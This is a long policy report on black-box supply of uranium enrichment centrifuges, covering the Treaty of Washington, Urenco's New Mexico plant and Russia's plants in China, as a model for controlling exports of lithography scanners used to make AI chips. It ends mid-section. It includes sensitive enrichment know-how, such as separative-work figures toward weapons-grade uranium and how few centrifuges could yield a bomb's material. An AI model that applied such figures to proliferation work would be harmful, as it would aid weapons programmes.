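# Black-box supply of uranium enrichment plants as a model for exporting chip lithography scanners

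## What black-box supply is and why centrifuge makers adopted it

Black-box supply means delivering a working machine or plant on terms meant to keep the recipient from learning how to design or build another. The best-known cases are in uranium enrichment, the industry that makes fuel for nuclear reactors and can also make material for bombs. Russia equipped several enrichment plants in China with its centrifuges, and a European firm, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), equipped one in New Mexico. Both arrangements raise the question of whether a state can let others use a machine without letting them learn to make it, and keep a say over how they use it. Governments now face the same question over lithography scanners, the machines that print advanced computer chips. The answer matters for proposals to limit AI by treaty, because a state with a lasting say over scanners would also have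 some say over the supply of AI chips.

### How a centrifuge plant works

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

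A gas centrifuge enriches uranium in a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor, which spins at high speed in a vacuum. According to *Module 4.0* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission course text, operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas, and the spin presses it into a thin layer against the rotor wall. The heavier molecules move outward, while the lighter ones stay slightly nearer the axis. Gas circulating slowly up and down the rotor multiplies this separation, so enriched gas collects at one end and depleted gas at the other. Fixed scoops at the ends draw off the two streams.

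A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. The NRC puts the enrichment effect of one stage at somewhat more than 1.05. Plants therefore connect their machines in a cascade, where pipes carry the enriched stream up to the next stage and return the depleted stream to the one below. Adding stages raises the enrichment, and adding machines side by side within a stage raises the quantity. A commercial plant holds tens of thousands of centrifuges.

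The industry measures this effort in separative work units (SWU), and gives a plant's capacity in SWU per year. The unit comes from a formula that assigns a value to uranium of any concentration x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the waste, minus the value of the feed, with each value multiplied by the material's mass in kilograms. If the feed is natural uranium and the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 4 per cent takes about 5.3 SWU to produce, and a kilogram of weapons material at 90 per cent takes about 193.

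A fuel plant is closer to making bomb material than those two figures suggest. To make one kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent, a plant must first make about 24 kilograms at 4 per cent, which takes 128 of the 193 SWU. By the time the uranium reaches 20 per cent, the plant has done about nine-tenths of the work. Bannink, who wrote a critical history of the enrichment company Urenco for the Dutch documentation centre Laka, calls the work beyond 5 per cent "virtually nil". That is too strong, since a third of the work remains, but most of the enrichment needed for a bomb has already been done in making reactor fuel.

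A plant with a capacity of a million SWU a year can supply around eight large reactors, according to Bannink. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its yardstick for one bomb. Producing that much takes roughly 5,400 SWU, or two days of such a plant's output. In practice the operators would have to re-pipe the cascades or send the product through them again, which takes time and which inspectors look for, but they would not need different machines. The European centrifuges in the NRC text deliver 40 to 100 SWU a year each, so on paper between 55 and 135 of them could produce the material for one bomb in a year, and a building for that many is not hard to hide.

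The Soviet Union used its enrichment plants to make uranium for both weapons and reactors. Three of its four enrichment sites made weapons uranium until 1988, according to *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004). One of the three, Novouralsk, was also the main export site and had been delivering reactor-grade uranium to France since 1973.

### What a delivered machine gives away

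Designing, manufacturing and running a centrifuge require different knowledge. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common but non-binding rules, defines these activities separately in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). "Development" covers design and the testing of prototypes, "production" covers manufacture, assembly and quality assurance, and "use" covers operation, installation, maintenance and repair. Under the guidelines, suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology". This is the technology a buyer would need to reproduce the machine, beyond what is needed to run it.

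The staff of a delivered plant inevitably learn how it operates, including the feed rates and pressures, how much electricity the machines draw and how often they fail. The design of a centrifuge is harder to work out from the outside, but anyone who opens one can measure the rotor, identify the alloy and see how the bearings are positioned.

Manufacturing knowledge is the best protected of the three because most of it is not in the machine. The NRC's *Appendix B to Part 110*, a list of centrifuge parts under American export control, describes rotors 75 to 650 millimetres across whose walls move at 300 metres a second or more. Makers have to hold very close tolerances to keep such a rotor balanced. Examining a finished rotor reveals the tolerances its maker reached, but not the sequence of forming, heat treatment and testing used to reach them. The NRC estimates that even experienced firms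 have needed about eight years to introduce each new series of machines.

The guidelines class installation and repair as "use", but both bring people close to the inside of the machine, so a supplier who wants to protect the design has reason to keep this work for its own staff. This arrangement suits centrifuges because the smaller European models are reliable enough that operators usually leave a failed one in place and isolate it from the cascade. A plant can therefore run without anyone on site opening a machine.

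Even under black-box supply, a recipient with good engineers, some dismantled machines and enough years may work out how to copy the centrifuges. Estimating how much black-box terms add to the delay requires looking at the record of actual plants.

### Secrecy before and after A. Q. Khan

Governments treated centrifuge designs as secrets well before anyone stole them. Burr (2015), which draws on declassified American documents, traces the policy to 1960. That year the contractor Union Carbide studied for the US Atomic Energy Commission how other countries might use centrifuges to make bombs. The company concluded that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult to build". Such a plant would need about four megawatts of power, while gaseous diffusion, the method then in use, needed hundreds or thousands. Union Carbide thought an industrial country could produce uranium for weapons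 in about five years, and a country with little industry could do so in eight with help from abroad.

During 1960 and 1961, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement to classify centrifuge technology. Nobody involved thought the agreement would fully prevent leaks. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, suspected that controlling the secret might be nearly impossible but judged it "worth trying".

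The three European governments then pooled their work under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed on 4 March 1970 and which entered into force in July 1971. They set up the company Urenco under it. The UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) gives the full text. Each state gave up commercial centrifuge work outside the partnership and gained the right to an equal share in the joint enterprises. A Joint Committee with one vote per state must agree unanimously before anyone transfers the information outside the three countries, licenses its use there or exports the equipment, so each government holds a veto. The partners also agreed to apply common secrecy rules, accept safeguards, keep the technology from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state build a bomb and ensure that the joint enterprises make no weapons-grade uranium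 for bombs. A state may leave on a year's notice once the treaty has run for ten years, but the duties on secrecy, weapons and safeguards stay in force until the partners have arranged for their continuation.

On paper this was a tight system. Its failure came from inside, and within a few years.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited the Almelo plant within a week, without clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year the Almelo plant gave him German centrifuge documents to translate and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of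 parts and materials.

*Part 1* (2021), a reading of a British archive file on the Khan affair, puts much of the blame on the Dutch. Khan's employers gave him secret papers through a misunderstanding about his clearance, and let him take documents home to translate. Nobody sought the Joint Committee's approval, which any national of a fourth country needed. The file also records that officials assumed a person with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge data, though the vetting had never been designed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, from Kernenergie in Nederland, reports that a Dutch official inquiry could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him.

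Pakistan gained more than drawings. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1979), the Labour MP Tam Dalyell listed centrifuge theory, metallurgical technique and, "possibly most important", knowledge of where a country with a tiny industrial base could buy the parts it could not make. Pakistan did buy such parts, including 6,200 steel tubes and the high-frequency inverters that control centrifuge motors. Bannink writes that some staff at the British firm that sold inverters to Pakistan guessed their purpose but expected them to rust in their packing cases. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after Khan's return, and had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan later sold centrifuges and parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

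Having complete centrifuges evidently did not enable Libya to build its own. Laufer records that Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and two of a more advanced type in 2000. It then ordered parts for 10,000 more from Khan's network, which had many of the parts made in Malaysia. But Libya had little industry, and a heavily industrialized country might be able to copy the machines.

The Netherlands told its partners about the breach only in June 1979, after the press had reported it. By December the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had taken it up with her Dutch counterpart, Dries van Agt. The Joint Committee's review, which ministers summarised in Hansard, found the existing security rules adequate in principle and called for closer monitoring of how the partners applied them. This did not prevent another leak between 1985 and 1990, when, according to Bannink, former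 employees of a German company that part-owned Urenco's German partner sold Iraq the blueprints of the newest Urenco centrifuge.

Both leaks came from people working in or around the supplier's organisation, not from a customer taking a machine apart. Black-box supply cannot stop an insider from leaking, but it can keep the number of insiders from growing each time the supplier equips another plant, which is probably the strongest reason centrifuge makers adopted it. Their own treaty also bound the Almelo partners to secrecy, and a company that sells enrichment does not want to train competitors. So when the three governments agreed with the United States in 1992 on a joint venture there, they needed terms that let them export the plant without sharing the knowledge behind it. The venture was to use what the preamble in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) calls the process developed in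 the three European countries. ETC, which Urenco now owns jointly with the French company Orano, develops and builds the centrifuges. Bannink describes the plants it equips as black boxes even to the companies that run them.

### What a scanner does

A lithography scanner shines light through or off a mask that carries a circuit pattern and projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times, layer by layer, to finish a chip. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, so the industry moved to deep ultraviolet (DUV) light when circuits became too small for visible light to print. The most advanced DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres and print the finest patterns.

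Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is hard to make and steer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes lasers that produce it by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with almost flawless mirrors. One scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, ships in 40 containers and cost a reported $350 million in 2023.

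The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. It also makes DUV scanners, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. ASML reportedly builds only about 15 per cent of an EUV machine itself and gets the rest from some 5,000 suppliers, including Zeiss in Germany, which makes the mirrors. The enabling technology is therefore spread over many firms in several countries, and no single set of drawings would contain it. This limits what a thief could get from any one place but increases the number of places to guard.

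The processors that train and run large AI models pack in as many transistors as the chipmaker can print. According to VerWey, all the most advanced ones of 2024 came from factories with EUV scanners. Companies without EUV are limited to less advanced chips. The same scanner can also print phone processors, much as one centrifuge cascade can enrich uranium for a power station or a weapons programme, and the machine's design does not determine how it is used. The Dutch government blocks sales of EUV scanners to Chinese firms on national security grounds.

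### The four parts of black-box supply

Terms of supply differ between deals but draw on the same few measures, which this report sorts into four groups: withheld know-how, supplier control of installation and repair, promises between governments, and outside inspection. The first two mainly guard against copying, while the last two mainly deal with what the recipient does with the machine. This grouping has no legal standing.

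- Withheld know-how means that the supplier hands over what the recipient needs to run the plant safely and keeps the enabling technology. The line is not always clean. ETC has had to share a limited amount of classified information with nuclear regulators who wanted assurance that the plants were safe.
- Supplier control of installation and repair means that the supplier's own people put the machines in and service them. The recipient's staff then have less occasion to look inside, and the supplier has a service it can withdraw. How much that threat is worth depends on how often the machine needs attention, which for scanners is a good deal more often than for centrifuges.
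- Promises between governments cover peaceful use, limits on enrichment and retransfer consent, the supplier state's right to approve or refuse any passing-on of the machine, its technology or copies of it. A promise of this kind can outlast the sale, and can reach equipment that the supplier never built. It needs a government willing to enforce it.
- Outside inspection, in the nuclear case, means IAEA safeguards: inspectors visit the plant, check its accounts of nuclear material and monitor it with instruments. They can find out that uranium has gone missing or that a cascade has enriched it too far. An engineer who studies a broken rotor diverts no uranium, and the accounts will balance.

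## The Treaty of Washington, 1992, clause by clause

To apply for a licence to build an American plant, Urenco had to show American regulators secret papers about its centrifuges. The Treaty of Almelo let it show them to outsiders only if all three partner governments agreed. The governments first agreed to a stopgap, which they signed with the United States on 11 April 1990. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1990) let Urenco pass classified and commercial information to a future joint venture, as far as the venture needed it to obtain licences or otherwise prepare to build. The Americans could use the classified information for peaceful purposes only. They could also show papers to people outside government where the licensing process required it, so more people could read them before any centrifuge was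 shipped to the United States.

The 1990 stopgap agreement had a one-year term, and the governments promised to try to finish a fuller treaty in that time. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom* (1993) records that they missed the deadline and, in April 1991, extended the agreement until a successor could replace it. The extension applied provisionally at first and entered into force on 7 July 1992, 17 days before they signed the successor.

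That successor is the Treaty of Washington of 24 July 1992. It has 14 articles and an annex, and the English text is in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland en het Verenigd* (1992), from the official Dutch treaty series. Some of the most important limits on the suppliers' control are in an Agreed Minute, in which the signatories confirmed how they understood certain articles. The minute is in English in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), from the German law gazette.

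### The parties and what they meant by technology

The treaty is between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands on one side and the United States on the other. The United States concluded it as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote (Garvey 2012, *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a legal memorandum for the US Congress). Urenco did not sign it. The governments made promises to one another about what companies would do, and each must enforce them through its own law.

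The recipient is a "Joint Venture" that Urenco and American industrial firms would set up under US law to build one "Installation" in the United States. The articles do not fix a location, which helped when the project moved from Louisiana to New Mexico. According to Power Magazine, the licensed operator still has Louisiana in its name.

Article I defines "centrifuge technology" as the technology developed under the Treaty of Almelo, including "information and know-how". The definition also covers information "incorporated in the design of (and produced by)" centrifuge equipment or components. Classified information is likewise defined to include secrets built into equipment, "however communicated".

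Legally, then, a rotor counts as information, just as a document does. A firm that ships a closed centrifuge to the United States transfers centrifuge technology even if it sends no drawings, and an engineer who measures the rotor acquires classified information just as if he had read a blueprint. This helps the supplier states a good deal, because they do not have to show that anyone took a document. The words "produced by" also cover the data that the machines generate when they run.

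No clause in the treaty expressly covers a centrifuge that Americans might build themselves after studying Urenco's. The suppliers could argue that the restrictions apply to such a copy because its design would presumably contain Almelo information.

In 2011 the four parties and France signed a near-copy of the 1992 treaty to cover any further American plants that Urenco or the French company Areva might build with ETC centrifuges (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, 2012). The changes help to show where the governments came to see gaps in the original. The 2011 agreement leaves the New Mexico plant under the 1992 treaty, so the improvements do not apply there.

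### Permission to transfer, with no sealed box

In Article II, the three governments undertake to permit the transfer of centrifuge technology to the joint venture "to establish, construct and operate the Installation". The United States undertakes to provide for the technology's transfer and use for the same purpose. A centrifuge factory or a second plant would fall outside that purpose.

Within that limit, the drafters put knowledge of design, manufacture and use under one heading and allowed the transfer of all three. They did not require that centrifuges arrive closed, that Urenco staff install them or that the operator leave broken ones unopened. The Annex mentions Urenco staff "providing technical support" at the plant, but only as a complication for its procedure.

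The treaty allows Urenco to transfer technology and leaves the company and its governments to decide how much, so it does not itself establish black-box supply. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* likewise states that the governments wanted to permit the transfer of classified information about the proposed plant and to apply the Almelo conditions in the United States as well. Article II allowed Urenco to deliver sealed machines, and would also have allowed it to deliver design drawings if the partners had wanted that.

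Each of the three governments can veto transfers under the older Treaty of Almelo. The Treaty of Washington preserves that veto because it requires them to permit transfers only "to the extent permitted by applicable treaties". The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) notes that the partners can refuse centrifuges to an outside country or attach conditions, and that they used this power with the United States through separate treaties. The Treaty of Washington is best read as the conditions they attached.

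### Peaceful use and safeguards

Article III contains the main American promise. The transferred technology and equipment, the plant, the nuclear material in it and the secret data it generates "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The promise also covers the enriched uranium the plant produces and any plutonium that forms when a reactor burns that uranium.

The United States had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, but the treaty gave the suppliers a legal ground for objecting if it used their centrifuges to make more. This also mattered in the suppliers' own countries, because the Almelo partners had promised each other to keep their joint enterprises out of bomb-making.

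The treaty does not define "peaceful". Garvey compares its wording with two other American agreements, one with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and one with Australia on laser enrichment. Both rule out use "for any military purpose". The 1992 text has no such phrase, and Americans later disagreed about whether reactors burning the plant's uranium could also make tritium for warheads. Article III also sets no limit on enrichment, so the treaty would allow the operator to produce highly enriched uranium for a research reactor, though the operator would need an American licence.

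Under Article IV, the suppliers could be sure that the plant would be eligible for IAEA inspection, but not that inspectors would come. Covered material in the United States "shall be subject to the application of international safeguards", but the United States meets this duty by carrying out its existing agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, it offers a list of civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The United States must add the plant to the list. The four governments also declare that the plant should come under safeguards equivalent to those at Urenco's European sites and stay under them, and they promise their "best endeavors" to achieve this.

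The Agreed Minute gives them some warning if the arrangement changes. The United States must tell them beforehand whether covered material is likely to be affected in any of three cases:

- its agreement with the IAEA ends or changes substantially;
- it moves to allow the reprocessing of spent fuel from civilian power reactors;
- it intends to send covered material to an American site that is not on the IAEA list.

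The Europeans may then ask for talks, but they cannot veto the step. The United States sets stricter terms for its own customers. The same minute records that its cooperation agreements with buyers of nuclear material include rights of consent over reprocessing and retransfer.

Article V adds a duty to guard the plant and its material at least as well as the IAEA recommends. This protects against theft and sabotage but does not limit what authorised staff may learn.

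### Passing things on

Article VI treats uranium and technology differently. The United States may export the plant's uranium if the recipient government gives assurances on peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection and further transfers that are at least equivalent to the American ones. Each new holder takes on the same duties and must pass them on to the next. The minute lists 18 countries and Taiwan as permitted recipients, in addition to the members of Euratom. The United States can add others by diplomatic note, and the suppliers have no right to object.

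The rule for centrifuge technology is much stricter. The technology "shall only be retransferred from the United States to parties to this Agreement", and Article I defines it broadly enough to cover machines and components as well as papers and know-how. The text provides no way to approve a transfer to an outsider, so the rule goes further than a requirement for retransfer consent. All four governments would have to change the treaty before the United States could send a Urenco centrifuge to Japan.

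The restriction in Article VI applies only at the American border. It does not stop technology from moving between firms inside the United States, and the suppliers cannot track it there. The minute states that the treaty creates no additional obligation "to track centrifuge technology in the United States", and the treaty gives the suppliers no right to request or check a list of machines. They rely on American law, which controls the technology to the extent that it is classified or proprietary.

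### State secrets and commercial secrets

Articles VIII to X set out how the Americans must treat classified information. Urenco's secret papers travel by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure route, and they go first to the NRC. The NRC gives them an American classification and must protect them at least as well as the European governments did. The suppliers hold one of their few real vetoes here, because the NRC cannot lower or remove that classification without the consent of the Tripartite Agency, which acts for the security authorities of the three European states.

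Under Article IX, either the NRC or one of the three European security authorities can authorise a person to see the information, so the Americans can clear their own people without asking the Europeans. The article also has no nationality rule, which is a little surprising after the Khan affair. The parties also wrote a joint security handbook, which may be stricter. The 2011 agreement includes a nationality rule in the treaty itself. Under that rule, a national of any country outside the five parties needs written consent from all the governments to see secret data generated in the United States.

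Article X obliges the NRC to inform the Tripartite Agency "without delay" if classified information is lost or disclosed without permission, or if there is reasonable suspicion of disclosure. The Dutch delay in reporting Khan's breach had shown the value of such a clause. But the United States alone investigates and decides whether to prosecute. It must use its best efforts to let the Europeans present evidence to the American authorities, and it must tell them whether a case went ahead and how it ended. The Europeans cannot send their own investigators or claim compensation under the treaty.

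Article XI protects commercial secrets. The US government may not use transferred information for any purpose outside the treaty, including a commercial one, unless the three governments consent in writing. This mattered in 1992 because the US government sold enrichment itself, and so was Urenco's competitor as well as its host. American officials must also give the company's trade secrets the same protection that American firms receive. If they expect to become unable to do so, they must give notice at once and then consult. The prohibition on use binds only the US government, so Urenco would have to rely on contracts and American courts against a rival firm or an American partner in the joint venture.

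### How the suppliers could respond to copying

Suppose Dutch officials learn that an American contractor is dismantling failed centrifuges to find out how to build them. If the contractor's staff lack authorisation, Article X applies, and the Dutch can press for a prosecution. If the NRC has cleared them, there may be no unauthorised disclosure to report. The Dutch would then have to argue that the work falls outside Article II's purpose of building and running the plant.

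They could raise the dispute under Article XIII, which has the governments consult "as necessary" on how to interpret or apply the treaty. Consultation is the only procedure available for a dispute. Garvey notes that the Euratom agreement, by contrast, provides for mediation, conciliation or arbitration. Dutch officials would have no right to inspect the plant. IAEA inspectors might already visit it, but they would have little reason to notice a missing rotor.

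Even if everyone agreed that the Americans had broken the treaty, no clause would allow the suppliers to shut the plant down or take their machines back. Their main recourse would be to refuse, through the Joint Committee, to supply more centrifuges and parts. This could hurt a plant that is still expanding, but it would do much less harm to one that already has all its machines.

### The Annex: keeping American data from Urenco

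The longest set of procedures in the treaty protects American secrets from Urenco, rather than the reverse. The US Atomic Energy Act has a category for secret nuclear information called Restricted Data, which can include data from a centrifuge plant in the United States even if a European company designed every machine. Urenco needs this data to know how its centrifuges perform. But American officials would ordinarily need a formal agreement under section 123 of the Act, which has to go before Congress, to send Restricted Data abroad.

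Article II lets Urenco see the plant's secret data under the procedure in the Annex, and provides that such access does not count as communicating Restricted Data from the United States. The Annex limits this access to information that is "not new to Urenco", meaning information of a type that the company already has from its European plants.

1. Urenco writes a Technology Guide, which the US government must review and accept. The guide describes the classified data that Urenco expects the plant to generate. For each type it gives the full range of possible values, the average range within it, and the kinds of faults and defects that occur. Urenco has to support this with records from its other plants, including their rarest and most extreme incidents. It may also use data from prototypes and computer models.
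2. Before any data leave for Urenco, a reviewer compares them with the guide. This person is a "derivative classifier", someone who applies existing secrecy rules to new material. The joint venture employs the reviewer, but the NRC has to approve the choice.
3. If the data fall within the guide, they go to Urenco by way of the NRC. If they do not, the reviewer holds them back and submits them through the NRC for the US government to assess.
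4. If American officials conclude that the data may be new, they consult Urenco and the three governments without disclosing the data. Urenco can then try to show that they would teach it nothing.
5. Once a year, or at some other regular interval, the NRC audits what Urenco has received. It compares a broad random sample with the guide and starts consultations at once if something appears to be new.
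6. Data that prove to be new stay in the United States, unless Urenco has already had access to them. The governments then consider whether more surprises are likely. If so, the US government must either find a practicable way to screen out the new data or seek a section 123 agreement.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the guide gives the average yearly failure rate for centrifuges as 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, with a full range of 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. In its first year the American plant loses 0.9 per cent of its centrifuges. This figure is above the average but within the full range, so the reviewer clears it and the NRC forwards it to Urenco.

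The following year, a power cut destroys 3 per cent of the machines in one cascade. This falls outside the guide, so the reviewer withholds the figure and the case goes to the US government, which calls in Urenco. US officials may not reveal the number, but they can presumably explain that it concerns failures after a loss of power. Urenco finds a record in its files of a similar power cut at Almelo that destroyed 4 per cent of a cascade. If the Americans accept the record, the figure does not count as new and can go to Urenco. The company may also ask to extend the guide, though the change would apply only to data generated afterwards.

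If Urenco finds no such record, the figure stays in the United States, and Urenco is not allowed to learn exactly how the centrifuge it designed failed. The drafters expected this to happen rarely, if ever, and called the transfer of new data a "remote possibility". They were probably right, as long as the plant used machines that Urenco already ran in Europe. If a new model went into service in the United States first, much of the guide would have to be based on prototype data and computer models.

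The drafters also acknowledged that the reviewer's duty is "subject to limitations" because Urenco's staff provide technical support at the plant. A Urenco technician who clears up after the power cut can see how many machines have stopped, whatever the reviewer decides about the report. The 2011 agreement requires the reviewer to be a US citizen but keeps the same exception.

The Annex disadvantages Urenco too. To prove what it already knows, the company must give American officials an organised account of how its centrifuges behave and break down, and the procedure includes no check on what Americans learn from the machines.

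The minute also confirms that the treaty does not affect Urenco's access to its own transferred technology, or restrict the company's use outside the United States of data generated outside the United States. Without this protection, an American official might have claimed that work done at Almelo had become subject to American control because the same machines were running in New Mexico.

### Entry into force, renewal and the duties that survive

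The treaty took effect on 1 February 1995, two and a half years after signature. That date appears in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*) and in a nuclear agreement between the UK and the United States that affirmed continuing cooperation under the 1992 text (UK government, 2018).

Article XIV sets a term of 30 years, after which the treaty continues automatically for "an additional period of fifteen years" unless the three governments or the United States give at least a year's notice that they wish to end the activities under it. The first term ran out at the end of January 2025, so either side would have had to give notice by about the start of February 2024.

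The treaty's automatic renewal has almost certainly taken effect, which carries it to early 2040. Automatic renewal needs no new document, so the evidence is indirect, but it is strong. The Dutch database shows no termination. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2024* covers the year in which the deadline for notice passed, and still lists the Treaty of Washington among the company's non-proliferation commitments. Nuclear News' *Urenco to add 2.1 million SWU of enrichment capacity at its* (2026) reported that Urenco announced in June 2026 that it would install up to 24 more cascades in New Mexico. The first should start production in 2032, and installation should continue through 2036. Urenco would hardly plan this if the treaty that lets it bring centrifuges into the United States had lapsed.

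What happens then is less certain, because the 1992 text provides for a single extension. The 2011 agreement allows "additional periods of fifteen years each", so it can be renewed indefinitely. For New Mexico, the governments will probably have to agree on new terms before 2040 if they want transfers to continue, since centrifuges installed as late as 2036 should still be running.

Under the second paragraph of Article XIV, the articles on peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection, retransfer and secrecy remain in force after the treaty ends. They last as long as any of the technology, material or equipment remains in the United States or under its control anywhere, or until the four governments agree that what is left is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The United States therefore could not escape these duties by letting the treaty expire, and the suppliers could stop sending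 centrifuges without giving up their legal claims over those already delivered.

The list of provisions that survive the treaty's expiry omits two that the suppliers might miss: Article II, which gives Urenco its access to the plant's secret data, and Article XIII, on consultation. After expiry, the centrifuges would stay in New Mexico and the Europeans would still have the American promises, but there would be no agreed procedure for raising a complaint about those promises.

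## Russian centrifuge plants in China and the Chinese centrifuges that followed, 1992–2023

On 18 December 1992, five months after the signing of the Treaty of Washington, Russia agreed to build a centrifuge plant in China. It went on to equip four, with a combined capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year. By 2023 China's total capacity was about 11 million SWU a year, and almost all of the capacity Russia had not supplied came from Chinese-made centrifuges. The Chinese case is therefore the best available test of whether a supplier can equip a capable industrial country with centrifuges and still keep it from learning to build them, though an imperfect one because Russia's terms were looser than "black-box supply" suggests.

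### Why Russia sold and China bought

China already knew how to enrich uranium in 1992. Two older plants had made uranium for weapons by gaseous diffusion, Lanzhou in Gansu province until 1979 and Heping in Sichuan until 1987 (Zhang, 2015, *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*). When China shifted its nuclear industry towards civilian work in the late 1980s, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) wanted to replace diffusion with centrifuges, which cost less to run. CNNC's pilot centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in Shaanxi province, called Project 405-1, did not work well, and in the early 1990s China decided to import a Russian plant to replace it.

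Russia needed the money. Its enrichment plants were running at little more than half their capacity in the early 1990s, according to Bukharin. He gives an estimated price of $150 million for the Hanzhong plant as of 1995, or about $300 per SWU of yearly capacity. The sale was part of a larger package that, according to Aladko's *Russia-China Cooperation in Nuclear Energy* (2023), also included two Russian power reactors at Tianwan and a Chinese commitment to buy Russian uranium for 30 per cent of the fuel at the Daya Bay nuclear station for five years. Russians involved in the project saw the risk of training a competitor. One told Bukharin in 2000, "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good".

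### Four phases and half a million machines

Russia delivered the plants in four phases. The table uses Zhang's dates and capacities. Its last column divides each capacity by the estimated output of one machine, which is 2.5 SWU a year for Russia's sixth-generation centrifuges, 3.2 for the seventh generation and 4.2 for the eighth.

| Phase | Site | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Start of operation | Russian generation | Machines needed |
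|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Hanzhong | 0.2 | February 1997 | Sixth | 80,000 |
| II | Hanzhong | 0.3 | January 1999 | Sixth | 120,000 |
| III | Lanzhou | 0.5 | July 2001 | Sixth | 200,000 |
| IV | Hanzhong | 0.5 | 2013, after trials from 2011 | Seventh and eighth | 120,000 to 155,000 |

The first three phases therefore needed about 400,000 machines. The same capacity would have required 10,000 to 25,000 European centrifuges rated at 40 to 100 SWU a year.

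The Russian machines deliver so little because they are small, with a rotor about half a metre long and at most about 12 centimetres across. The short length keeps the rotor "subcritical", meaning it runs below the speed at which it would start to bend and shake itself apart. A longer, "supercritical" rotor separates more uranium, but its designers have to damp the vibration as it speeds up. Bukharin writes that Soviet planners chose the short rotor because they judged their industry best suited to producing relatively simple, reliable items in large numbers.

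Operators stack the machines in columns, usually three or four levels high, with two rows of ten machines on each level. The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis estimates in *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that the first three phases contain 5,600 columns. Dividing 400,000 machines among them gives about 71 per column. A three-level column holds 60 and a four-level column holds 80, so the figure of 400,000 looks sound.

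A design is harder to keep secret when the customer has this many copies of it. At a hypothetical failure rate of one machine in a thousand per year, 400 centrifuges would fail each year at the three plants, and an engineer would need only a few of them to study the design.

Sources disagree about which generation of centrifuge Russia sent first. A Rosatom official and most later accounts say the sixth. Bukharin, writing in 2004, thought the machines might be fifth-generation and quoted Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, as saying the technology was 15 years old. Either way, the machines were older than the seventh generation, which Russia began installing in its own plants in 1996 or 1997, about when phase I opened. Holding back the newest machines gave Russia some protection, since a customer who copied the older ones would get a design that Russia was already replacing.

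### Why the published dates differ

Accounts of the agreements mix government documents with commercial contracts. The two governments signed the main agreement on 18 December 1992. The parties signed a contract for the first two phases in March 1993, which is probably why Zhang refers to a 1993 agreement. A protocol of 27 December 1996 added the Lanzhou plant.

The governments agreed on the fourth phase on 6 November 2007, after discussing how much capacity to include for more than a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia and China deal on uranium, enrichment and power* (2007). The commercial agreement followed on 23 May 2008. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia and China sign enrichment plant agreement*, it was signed by Tenex, Russia's state exporter of enrichment, and its Chinese counterpart, and the contracts were worth over $1 billion, including deliveries of enriched uranium.

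In the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China is believed to operate indigenous enrichment plant*, the Rosatom official dates the original agreement to 1991, but Russia's official treaty bulletin dates it to December 1992. The official may have been thinking of when the talks began.

The opening dates vary more. For phase I, Bukharin gives 26 March 1997, while a trade-press report collected in WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues* gives March 1998. Dates for phase II range from August 1998 to April 2000. A new plant passes several milestones that someone might call its opening. Zhang allows about a year for construction and installation and another for trials, adjustment and the regulator's approval. Builders finished phase IV in 2011, the regulator approved the preparations for feeding in uranium in November 2012, and normal operation began in 2013.

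### What China promised

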